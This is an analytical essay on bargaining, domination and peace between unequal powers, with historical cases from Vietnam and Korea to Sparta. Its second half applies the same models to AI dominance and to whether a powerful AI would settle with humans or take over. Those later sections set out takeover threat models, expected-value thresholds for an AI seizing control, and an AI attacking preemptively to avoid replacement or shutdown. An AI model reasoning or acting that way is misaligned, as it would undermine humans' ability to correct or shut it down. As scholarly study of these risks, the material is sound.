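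China's failures explain why it stopped invading, but not why the victors then sent tribute. Vietnam's new ruler sent a mission to Beijing soon after he had driven the Chinese out. He gave up little by paying tribute, since he kept his army, laws and government, and it gave China a reason not to invade again. The terms were probably this light because Vietnam had shown it could fight. Japan was protected by the sea and could reject even light terms. In 1382 a Japanese prince refused to acknowledge Chinese overlordship, and the Ming threatened to invade but never did.

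*War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,200 entries on violence in the region between 1365 and 1789, and concludes that relations between China and Vietnam were stable and legitimate. Records of violence are good evidence of stability but weaker evidence of legitimacy, which depends on what people believed.

Korea's history shows that tribute is a poor guide to belief. When Japan invaded in 1592, Ming armies helped to drive it out, at a cost of about two years of the Chinese government's revenue. Hui notes that the Ming acted because Japan's real target was China, but many Koreans were grateful for generations. In 1637 the Manchus forced Korea to submit to them instead, and seven years later they took Beijing. Korea resented the Manchus, but it sent them tribute with much the same ceremonies it had performed for the Ming,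 whom it respected. Its scholars went on dating private writings by the last Ming emperor's reign, and in 1704 its king built an altar to the Ming in the palace grounds.

### The United States and Canada

American armies invaded Canada in 1775 and 1812 and failed both times. The two countries have not fought a war since 1815, although the United States now has more than eight times as many people and spends over thirty times as much on its armed forces. British protection explains much of the first century of peace, because attacking Canada would have meant war with the British Empire. Later the United States had little to gain from conquest, since it could buy what it wanted from Canada.

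Canadians have had good chances to refuse American wishes. In 1911 voters threw out a government that had agreed to freer trade with the United States, and in 1988 they re-elected one that had done the same. Canada kept relations with Cuba after 1959 and stayed out of the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, without serious punishment. It also spent well under 2% of its national income on defence for most of the past three decades, as one would expect from Lake's findings. Judged by the three conditions of information, organisation and refusal, Canada's peace with the United States was about as clear a case of accepted peace as any between such unequal neighbours.

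Canada alone could never have won a war against the United States, but it has other means of resisting: its own government, allies in Europe, and goods that the United States needs, including about 60% of American crude oil imports. But Canada depends far more on trade between the two countries than the United States does. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, and these are worth nearly a fifth of its national income. American goods exports to Canada are worth little more than 1% of American income.

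In January 2025 Donald Trump said he would use "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States, and in March he put tariffs of 25% on many Canadian goods. Canada imposed tariffs in return. About nine in ten Canadians told pollsters they opposed joining the United States, and in April they re-elected a governing party that had been more than 20 points behind in January. In June Canada signed a defence partnership with the European Union, but it also dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canadians had accepted peace with a much stronger neighbour on the condition that they stayed independent and could say no. When Trump threatened that condition, the trade that had helped make the peace attractive became a means of pressure.

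## Can a side be made permanently unable to resist?

Canada had several ways to answer American pressure. A side with none would have to accept whatever terms it was given. In *Of Justice*, a section of his moral *Enquiry* of 1751, Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but "incapable of all resistance". He thought our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would own things only as long as we allowed it, and our kindness would be their only protection.

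Hume reached this conclusion because he thought rules of justice exist only where they are useful. People respect each other's property because they all gain from a system in which everyone does. Starving people in a besieged city might die if they followed such rules, and people with unlimited abundance would not need them. A side that can take what it likes from helpless creatures without losing anything gains nothing from the rules either. In the bargaining model, the disarmed side could keep 0.001 of the prize because the stronger side would lose that much by crushing it. Hume's creatures could not inflict even that loss, so in the model they would keep nothing.

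The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), pointed out that children don't make the rules of justice either, yet the rules adults agree on can give them rights. On her more charitable reading, Hume meant that the powerless can't depend on justice to protect them, not that it could never do so. She also noted that his creatures can resent their position even though they can't change it.

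One of Hume's examples suggests that kindness is poor protection for the weaker side. He wrote that Europeans were so much more powerful than Native Americans that they were "tempted" to imagine Native Americans could not resist, and then abandoned both justice and humanity in their treatment of them. He was more hopeful about women. Men in many countries had reduced them to something like slavery, and men acting together were strong enough to keep them there, but he thought women could usually win over individual men and so break up the alliance.

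### Promises made under threat

In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that a conqueror gains dominion over a beaten enemy when the enemy agrees to serve him in return for his life and bodily liberty, "and not before". Hobbes thought this promise bound him to obey even if he made it in fear of death, which Rousseau later denied. But a prisoner in chains has promised nothing, so Hobbes thought he could justly break out and kill his captor.

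By this reasoning, a conqueror who keeps the defeated physically helpless has less right over them than one who lets them move freely on their word. The second conqueror needs their word because they can still hurt him. Hobbes argued earlier in *Leviathan* that humans are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. If that were false and one man had irresistible power, he wrote, that man would have no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit. Hobbes thought only God had such power.

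Philip Pettit's account of freedom leads to a different verdict on Hume's creatures. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer for it. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but he still has to keep his master in a good mood, and he has no remedy if the mood changes. For Pettit, only a check that the master can't remove would end the domination.

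The philosopher Matthew Kramer objected with the story of a gentle giant. The giant could easily enslave the village where he was born, but he has no wish to and leaves to live alone in the hills. Kramer thought the villagers were about as free as they would have been without him, because the chance that he would interfere was close to nil. That seems correct as long as the villagers have good reason to trust the giant, but it is less reassuring over several generations. If his heirs inherit his strength, each would need the same temperament, and the villagers would have no influence over whether they had it.

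### Carthage and the helots

Rome destroyed Carthage and enslaved the roughly 50,000 people who surrendered from its citadel, which was about as complete as domination has ever been. The Carthaginian state was gone, but people who shared its culture survived nearby. Utica and other neighboring towns had sided with Rome and kept their land, and people in the region still spoke Punic, the Carthaginian language, more than five hundred years later.

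Destroying the city also meant giving up whatever Rome might have got from it. Carthage had paid Rome 200 talents of silver a year for fifty years after its earlier defeat, finishing in 151 BC, two years before the last war began. A ruler who wants the weaker side's labour or money has to keep it alive, which makes complete domination difficult.

For more than three centuries, Sparta tried to keep the people of neighbouring Messenia unable to resist. After conquering them, mostly in the seventh century BC, it made them *helots*, serfs who farmed the land for Spartan citizens. The helots far outnumbered the citizens, and Herodotus reports seven of them for each Spartan in the army at Plataea in 479 BC. According to Plutarch, who drew on Aristotle, Spartan magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not be a religious offence, and young Spartans went out at night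 to murder the strongest. The evidence comes almost entirely from outsiders, and Plutarch wrote centuries after the events.

The helots were never as helpless as Hume's creatures. When an earthquake wrecked Sparta in about 464 BC, many of them revolted and held out on Mount Ithome for years, perhaps as many as ten. Sparta let the rebels leave on condition that they never came back. Athens settled them at Naupactus, and in 425 BC some of their descendants returned with an Athenian force to raid Spartan territory and encourage more helots to desert.

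Thebes ended Spartan rule over Messenia. It beat the Spartan army at Leuctra in 371 BC, killing about 400 of the 700 Spartan citizens present. The Theban general Epaminondas then invaded Spartan territory and helped the Messenians found an independent city. Other helots, who lived closer to Sparta, remained serfs for much longer. Xenophon reports that when the Thebans approached, Sparta offered freedom to any helot who would defend it, and more than 6,000 volunteered, enough to frighten the Spartans. Thousands of helots seem to have preferred their masters' promise of freedom to the risks of joining the invader, although Aristotle thought helots were always waiting for their masters' misfortunes.

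### What has limited domination so far

Rulers need other people's labour and soldiers, but a ruler who arms the people he dominates restores some of their ability to resist. Hume observed in an essay of 1741 that a sultan could drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his guards like men, because he depended on their opinion of him. Sparta depended on helots for its food and increasingly for its armies. In 424 BC it sent 700 of them north as heavy infantry, and it later freed the survivors.

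Outsiders can intervene, as Athens and Thebes did, even if they don't care about the people they help. Thebes wanted to cripple Sparta, and freeing its workforce was an effective way to do it.

Rulers also quarrel and die. Enslaved people made up nearly 90% of the population of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, when they revolted in August 1791. The colony's white population and its free people of colour were already fighting over political rights, and the revolution in France had divided the government that might have sent an army. Haiti became independent in 1804. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's death in March 1953 was enough to change policy. Within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that released about 1.2 million prisoners, although the prisoners had gained no power.

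These limits don't guarantee anyone's freedom, and they can take centuries to have an effect. But they help explain why full domination of a living people has so far been temporary or incomplete.

### How AI might remove the limits

A ruler whose machines did the farming, policing and fighting would need nobody's cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that large numbers of capable AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, so a state could turn money directly into labour. They also warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

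Powell worried that guarding an opponent for ever could cost more than eliminating it once. In the earlier example, guarding against a revolt cost 0.33 over eleven periods, while a war cost only 0.1. If AI made surveillance cheap enough to cut the cost of guarding to 0.001 per period, the total would fall to 0.011. The stronger side would have less reason to destroy the weaker one, but it could also afford to hold it down for much longer.

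Outsiders could not intervene if one power ruled everywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such an order a *singleton*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition, in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom counted a democratic world government as one possible form, so a singleton would not have to be a tyranny.

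A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. The holder could use it to create a singleton, but might choose not to. Several states could also create a singleton by agreement, even if none of them had such an advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military superiority that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid and water supply with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still answer with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that threat and leave the rival at the state's mercy. They suggest that AI might make this possible by locating hidden missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence work.

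The defence would have to be extremely good. If a rival has 200 warheads and each has an independent 99% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all 200 is only about 13%. It rises to 82% if the chance for each one is 99.9%. A government that expects to lose even one large city may decide that the war isn't worth it, so a rival with a few surviving missiles would still have a great deal of leverage.

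According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the quickest route to such a lead is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. If two countries were level and one started six months before the other, it would make as much progress in those six months as would previously have taken five years. The other would make only half a year's progress in that time, so it would be four and a half years behind when it started.

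But if the two then advanced at the same speed, the gap would stop growing. Amadori and colleagues report that people who expect one actor to dominate make a stronger claim, that any gap could only widen. That is true only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. Diminishing returns or a shortage of chips and electricity might let others catch up. Some researchers, including Matthew Barnett, doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead to defeat everyone else.

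### Rulers that don't die

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers how long a dominant institution could last with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and an institution that competently pursued them, for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

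Software doesn't age. An institution could store its goals in many places, compare the copies and repair any that had changed. It could staff itself with AI systems that shared those goals, leaving no ambitious general to take over. If one of these systems began to reason differently, the others could restore it to an earlier state.

An institution can protect a stored instruction well by keeping several independent copies and following the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the majority of three copies has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong, and the majority of five has about a 0.001% chance. But to have an even chance of surviving a million years, the institution would have to keep its total risk of collapse, from all causes, below about seven in ten million a year.

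The argument shows at most that such an institution is possible if someone can build AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given. In a later piece for Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill lists other ways the future could become fixed: the settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings. He says he is not very confident that these will happen.

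### Rivals who see it coming

A state on the verge of a strategic monopoly would alarm its rivals while they could still hurt it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to sabotage its AI projects, and call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Spies could find out where the important work was being done. Insiders could tamper with training data, hackers could attack cooling systems and power stations, and as a last resort missiles could hit the data centres. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long and cost far more, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

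In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) considered three ways a state might race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then the state would have no reason to race. It might hide its progress, but this would be very hard for a project that used so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend much time on safety. The danger is preventive war, and it is greater because the losers of the race might never get another chance.

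They add that espionage presents the leading state with a dilemma, because rivals can keep up if they can steal its research but have more reason to attack if they can't.

Sabotage might not work, however, or even happen. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that the standoff holds only while countries can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them. They probably can while advanced AI requires many thousands of specialised chips, but that could change. Governments have also seriously considered preventive attacks and then held back. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building its own. A leading state might therefore gain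 a larger lead than Hendrycks and colleagues expect, or might gain that lead and choose not to use it.

### Winning the race and losing control

A state that got through this period might not control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if the assumption that makes racing attractive is true. Superintelligence can give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improve too fast for rivals to respond, and that would also leave very little time for the people trying to control it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but Hendrycks and colleagues thought it was the likely result of a full-speed intelligence recursion with the safeguards available when they wrote.

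This may still not deter a government. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will race. It would hold back if inspections could cut the chance of China building one to 5%.

Katzke and Futerman think each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. They set the payoff for racing alone low because they think the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. A government that was sure it could avoid all three might value winning alone at more than 10, and it would then race whatever its rival did.

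An AI that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower domestic opposition, so the winner's own institutions would be at risk from whoever controls it, perhaps one company or a few officials. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an economic version of this risk, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. He calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

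These are good reasons not to race, but weaker reasons to think that nobody would end up dominated. If the winning state loses control of its AI, the AI may hold the advantage instead. If a small group captures the state, that group may rule both citizens and foreigners. The weaker side would benefit only if the failure broke up the advantage, for example by setting two groups with comparable AI systems against each other. Each group might then want the weaker side as an ally, much as Thebes found the helots useful against Sparta.

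### Would it last?

An order that had survived all this would lack the weaknesses that brought down Sparta's rule over Messenia. It would not need helots, have neighbours or depend on a shrinking class of citizens. It might still change from within. Comparing copies catches random errors, but not a mistake that every copy shares. If the designers got the goals slightly wrong, the institution would preserve that mistake along with everything else.

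Old instructions also have to be applied to new situations. An order to "protect the nation" might have an obvious meaning when it is written but be unclear a thousand years later, if people have merged with machines or moved to other planets. The institution could keep AI copies of the people who wrote its instructions to decide such questions. But two copies that had learned different things might disagree, and an institution that stopped its copies from learning would cope badly with anything unexpected.

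Drift of this kind would change what the rulers wanted without necessarily weakening them. The Soviet amnesty of 1953 was such a change, and a change in the other direction would have been just as easy. A singleton could slowly become crueller without losing its control. The weaker side could regain its capacity to resist only if the rulers divided, made a serious mistake or decided to give power away.

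No one can usefully estimate how long such an order would last. The evidence that it would be hard to establish seems stronger than the evidence that it would be permanent, because rivals, accidents and power struggles are familiar, while nobody has ever run an institution staffed by loyal machines. But none of these objections shows that permanent domination is impossible, and even an order that lasted far less than a million years could span the entire lives of people under it.

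### A stable order without a settlement

Under a settlement, each side gets something in return for not fighting and would lose something if the other broke the deal. A fully dominated side has nothing to offer in return, because it couldn't fight anyway. The stronger side may announce terms and even keep to them, but it can change them whenever it likes.

Thucydides tells a story in which the Spartans broke such a promise. In the fifth century BC, they invited the helots to name those who had served best in war and promised to free them. About 2,000 were chosen, and they put on garlands and went round the temples to celebrate. The Spartans then secretly killed them, because they thought the men with the spirit to claim their freedom first were the most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt the story, since Thucydides is the only early source. But a side that can't punish a broken promise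 does face this danger, and the helots were far more able to resist than Hume's creatures.

An order can be stable even if its treatment of the weaker side is not. Full domination makes it very likely that the same side will be in charge next year, but it gives the weaker side no assurance about food, land or safety, because the stronger side can change any of these without a struggle.

The citizens of Bostrom's democratic singleton would not be fully dominated if they could remove their leaders. No outside power could overthrow the singleton, but the people inside could still organise and refuse to cooperate. Their votes would be less secure if machines did all the policing and most of the work. Officials who lose an election usually leave partly because soldiers, police and civil servants would stop obeying them, but they could stay in office if machines kept carrying out their orders.

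## Would a powerful AI prefer a settlement with humans to a takeover?

An AI that ran a ruler's police and armies might end up holding power itself. Even if it could take over the world, it would not necessarily gain by trying. In the bargaining model, a much stronger side settles if it would lose something by fighting and each side can trust the other to keep the terms. How far this applies to an AI depends on how much it would lose in a takeover, how likely the attempt would be to succeed, and how much it could get peacefully.

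Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a settlement. (He is not the Barnett who wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* with Scher.) He accepts that AI systems may have goals very different from ours and may hide them while they are weak. But he thinks they will keep trading and compromising under laws that developed from today's, and that humans will keep substantial rights and perhaps a lot of wealth. He began a 2024 reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* with the point that taking over the world violently has drawbacks.

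### Rivals and allies

Barnett doubts that any AI could take over while others of similar strength opposed it. Wealth, military power and company revenue are spread very unevenly, but a single holder rarely has more than 80% of any of them, and he expects power among AI systems to follow the same pattern. Critics suggested that he also compare species. Humans dominate all other animals despite rivalries among themselves.

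AI systems also wouldn't have to be united to take power from humans. One critic pointed out that Spain conquered much of the Americas while it was quarrelling with England. Barnett replied that the conquerors and the conquered had separate laws and histories, whereas AI systems would develop inside human institutions. That difference is real, but a shared legal system doesn't always protect the weak. The United States Supreme Court ruled in favour of the Cherokee in 1832, but the army forced them off their land six years later.

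If AI systems could coordinate perfectly, competition between them would not protect anyone. Barnett expects them to get better at coordinating gradually, so people would notice the danger and could pull back. He also thinks different companies will train different systems, and that even identical copies might each want resources for themselves. Critics answered that people often notice a danger and do little about it, as with climate change.

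In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) describes how AI systems might gradually learn to act together, first by striking against the companies that employ them, then by pooling money for research, and later by paying for police forces to protect themselves. They wouldn't need their own state to go to war, since most modern wars are civil wars. Goldstein thinks governments that kept AI systems as slaves would give them a strong motive to rebel. Barnett agrees that a shared grievance could unite them, and suggests giving them legal rights to prevent this.

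An AI that needs allies has less to gain from a takeover. It would probably have to share control with systems whose goals differ from its own, as Carlsmith notes in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. He adds that the classic arguments about AI risk are mostly about a single AI and much less about coalitions. Barnett's argument from competition is therefore strongest against the scenario in those classic arguments, in which one system suddenly overpowers everyone else.

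### What a war would cost an AI

War uses up resources, and the side that starts it may lose, so Barnett thinks an AI would usually do better to get rich within the law, even if it could win a war. Critics replied that the losses might be tiny compared with what the AI could gain. If an AI hoped to use most of the Sun's energy, rebuilding after a war on Earth might delay it by 50 years, which would hardly matter in a plan lasting millions of years.

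If an AI places a very high value on controlling the future, the damage from a war gives it less reason to settle than the risk of defeat does. Suppose it values control at 1,000,000, and a war would destroy 100, or 0.01% of that value. A 1% chance of losing everything would add an expected loss of 10,000. If the AI valued control even more, the expected loss from defeat would grow in proportion, while the damage would become a smaller share of the total. Humans would therefore have leverage over a very ambitious AI mainly through their chance of beating it, and much less through the damage they could do before they lost.

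An AI that got rich peacefully would still have to protect its wealth. Critics asked who would control the weapons, because armed rulers have often seized other people's property or taxed it heavily. If humans controlled the armies, an AI might want its own weapons for protection, and humans would then be unsure whether it would use them only for that.

### Too weak to be worth defeating?

Barnett argues that the weaker humans are, the less an AI would gain by defeating them, because they wouldn't threaten its power. But the AI would also lose less in the fight. Suppose humans own 5% of the world's resources and the AI would use up 6% in a war to seize them, so it would lose 1% by attacking. If humans later own only 1% and a war would use up only 0.1%, the AI could gain 0.9% by attacking. Growing weaker protects humans only if the amount the AI could seize falls by more than the amount it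 would use up in the war.

Humans could also threaten a powerful AI even if they were much weaker than it. Critics pointed out that as long as people can build new AI systems, they might build one with different goals that could compete with the first. A defeated country usually needs years to rebuild its army, but a company with a large data centre might train a rival AI in months. This ability would give humans some leverage, but it would also give the AI a reason to stop them. The AI could do so without killing anyone, by controlling the supply of advanced chips, but humans would then lose one of their best means of resisting.

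If an AI could monitor every data centre with few resources, it might otherwise leave humans alone. If it couldn't, it would have Powell's reason for eliminating an opponent, which is that guarding against the opponent indefinitely can take more resources than defeating it.

### A lead that might not last

Another reply to Barnett is that an AI with an advantage over humans might expect to lose it. Powerful AI could help researchers learn how to build systems that reliably share human goals. Once humans had such systems on their side, an AI with other goals would lose its advantage. If it foresaw this, it might decide to attempt a takeover while it still could. This is the problem of preventive war, with the AI as the side whose position is getting worse.

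The argument doesn't require humans to solve alignment. As another critic noted, an AI might expect the next generation of AI systems to have goals that suit it even less than human goals do. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking over this year, values success at 100 and failure at 0, and expects a newer model to replace it next year. A takeover attempt is worth 30 to it, so it would accept a payment worth 40 to stay peaceful. But if most of the payment was due after the replacement arrived, humans could cancel it and the AI could do little in response.

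A deal that avoided this problem would have to transfer a lot of power quickly, and it isn't clear how anyone could arrange that. If AI systems could own property but not vote, they might acquire 95% of the world's capital within a few years, and governments would be strongly tempted to tax or seize it. Giving AI systems votes would mean abandoning the principle of one person, one vote, because an AI could make a million copies of itself before an election. An AI that negotiated openly would also lose the advantage of surprise.

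Barnett thought this was a better argument for a sudden, violent takeover than the others he had heard. He still expects many competing groups, some including both humans and AI, rather than misaligned AI systems on one side and humans with their loyal AI systems on the other. He wants institutions flexible enough that no group feels it has to attempt a coup. That might work if the change takes decades, but the problem is hardest if the change takes two or three years.

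Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thought it could be much higher in the very long run. Critics objected that far more than usual could happen in 50 years if AI systems think and act much faster than people. If events moved ten times as fast and the risk rose in proportion, the 10% chance would become about 65%. Barnett replied that wars don't seem to have become more frequent as economic growth sped up, and that people may prefer AI systems that think slowly and well. Neither side has any record of conflicts between fast-thinking machines to test its view against.

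### Misjudging who would win

Barnett accepts that war can happen if one side is irrational, refuses to compromise or misjudges its chances. Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that misjudgement is especially likely between humans and AI.

In his version of the model, war destroys a fraction *d* of a prize worth 1, and the winner gets the rest. If the AI wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. Both sides do at least as well from peace as from war if the AI's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (The preprint mistakenly gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what war is worth to humans.) With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, any share from 0.4 to 0.6 for the AI meets this condition.

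Now suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while humans think they have a 60% chance. The AI will insist on at least 0.56 and humans on at least 0.48. These add up to 1.04, so no division will satisfy both. If both knew the true odds, there would be a division that each preferred to fighting.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war. Nobody has fought this kind of war, and much of it might take place inside computer networks. Germs and poison gas that kill people wouldn't harm software. Researchers also have a limited understanding of how AI systems make decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

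Goldstein recognises that two sides can both be very unsure who would win a war and still agree on the odds. But he thinks an AI and a human government might analyse the same evidence differently, and that each would have reasons to bluff. He also expects some human leaders to regard AI systems as docile tools that could never win. If humans were certain of victory in the example above, they would insist on 0.8 of the prize, and the AI would fight if it thought its chance of winning was above 25%.

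He limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, which could carry out cyberattacks or drone attacks but could also lose. He compares a vastly stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to bargain because the ants can do almost no harm. His reasons for expecting war therefore apply mostly to a period when AI is already dangerous but humans still have considerable leverage.

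### Deals that change who is stronger

The balance of power would keep shifting during that period. Goldstein expects AI systems to improve as companies train them with more data and computing power, and perhaps much faster once they can improve themselves. This shift would give humans a motive for preventive war and the AI a motive to attack first.

He is especially worried about sudden jumps in ability, because bargaining can work better when change is gradual. Some of the jumps researchers have reported may come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has ten steps and an AI's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 60%. The underlying improvement is modest, which is only partly reassuring because a cyberattack may also need every step to succeed.

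The most important issues the two sides would bargain over would also affect their strength. Humans would want an off-switch and limits on how much the AI could improve itself. Whichever side gave way on either demand would be weaker in the next negotiation. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since allowing some of it means allowing some shift in power.

Peace might last if power shifts in small steps, as in Fearon's later model. Humans might let an AI improve itself a little each year and never choose to fight, but they might eventually be unable to resist.

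### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause of war is a lack of *focal points*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. Armies have sometimes halted at a river or a coastline, and most have avoided using nuclear weapons or gas. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each does badly by cooperating alone. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

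| | Humans choose total war | Humans choose limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI chooses limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If each side expects the other to hold back, both do best by holding back, and each gets 0.4. If each expects total war, both choose total war, and each gets 0.1. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

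Human enemies can often guess how far the other side will go because they have similar things to lose. Each has cities and civilians, so each can spare the other's in the hope of protecting its own. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no civilians, and that any copy of it might be able to fight. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so humans could hardly attack them without killing their own people. But an AI would presumably still want to protect its data centres and power supply, so the two sides might agree to spare what the other wants to protect.

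The lack of focal points better explains why a war might escalate than why it would start. If both sides expect any war to be total, they expect it to be more destructive, which gives them more reason to avoid it. If a limited war would destroy a fifth of the prize and a total war half, fear of total war would widen the bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to war, from a fifth of the prize to half. Without focal points, a war between humans and AI could therefore be less likely but much more destructive.

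### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith's framework helps to show how much depends on the AI's chance of success. He considers how much the AI values its best peaceful option (*B*), how much it would value having taken over (*S*), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (*I*), its chance of success (*q*) and how it values a failed attempt (*F*). He doesn't give a formula, but if the AI weighs each outcome by its probability, it will attempt a takeover when

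*q* × (*S* − *I*) + (1 − *q*) × *F* > *B*.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and the AI has no objection to lying or killing. If its best peaceful option is worth 60, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure is worth −100, perhaps because humans would delete the AI and undo its work, the threshold rises to 80%. If the AI also dislikes lying and killing enough to lower the value of success by 30, the threshold rises to 94%.

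When success is almost certain, these restraints have much less effect. If success was worth 100 and failure −100, an AI with no scruples and a 99.9% chance of success would value the attempt at 99.8. An AI that refuses to kill might still find a way to take over without killing if it had many routes to choose from. If it had only one or two, a refusal to deceive people could rule them all out.

Bostrom once imagined an AI whose task was to make at least one paperclip, and which took over the world so that it could keep checking that it had succeeded. Suppose the paperclip is worth 100 to the AI and the extra certainty is worth 0.01. If the AI would lose the paperclip in a failed takeover, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99.99%. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little Bostrom imagined the AI would have to risk or give up to take over.

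Even an ambitious AI might not want the kind of takeover available to it. Carlsmith compares this to a person who would gladly receive a flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. A takeover could also be too slow to serve the AI's goal. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month.

According to the international safety report, AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control in February 2026. But in October, Christiano saw a real chance that systems able to defeat humans would emerge within 18 months.

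In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) treats strategic planning and long-term aims as likely to emerge by default. Whether an AI seeks power would depend on its incentives, including how easy a takeover would be and how well humans can control it. He hopes that weaker AI systems, for which takeover is a bad bet, can help make later ones safe. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* was sceptical, arguing that an AI capable enough to be useful for this would have to value a fair reward for its help more than its chance of taking over, and that humans would need a reliable way to check its work.

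### When fighting pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns 1 in each period that it runs. In every period there is a probability *s* that humans shut it down for good. The AI values each period's reward at a fraction *g* of the previous one's, so a *g* close to 1 makes it very patient. Cooperation is then worth

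1 / (1 − *g*(1 − *s*)).

If the AI instead seizes control immediately, it pays a one-time cost *C*, earns nothing in the first period and is safe from then on. This is worth

*g* / (1 − *g*) − *C*.

A patient AI (*g* = 0.99) with a 1% chance of shutdown in each period values cooperation at 50.25 and seizing control at 99 − *C*, where *C* is its loss from fighting. It gains by fighting if *C* is below 48.75, or nearly 49 periods' reward. A less patient AI (*g* = 0.9) with a 10% chance of shutdown gains only if *C* is below 3.74. With *g* = 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, an AI wouldn't fight even if *C* were zero.

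Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would gain by fighting, humans who see this will try to shut it down, and the AI has no reason to cooperate. Conflict is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone. Saklakov says the same holds if the AI would neither gain nor lose by fighting. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because each side may still attack if it expects the other to.

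These results rest on strong assumptions. There is one AI and one united human authority, and each knows the other's incentives. A takeover always succeeds, and the AI can't become stronger by waiting. The two sides also have no way to bargain.

Changing the assumption about success makes a large difference. Suppose the patient AI would lose 1 by attempting a takeover and would be shut down if it failed. It would need a better than 52% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

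Peace is also easier if the two sides can bargain. If the patient AI had to sacrifice 10 units of payoff to seize control, humans could make cooperation the better choice for it by cutting the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period. But they would be giving up most of their ability to stop the AI, and it would have to believe that they wouldn't change their minds.

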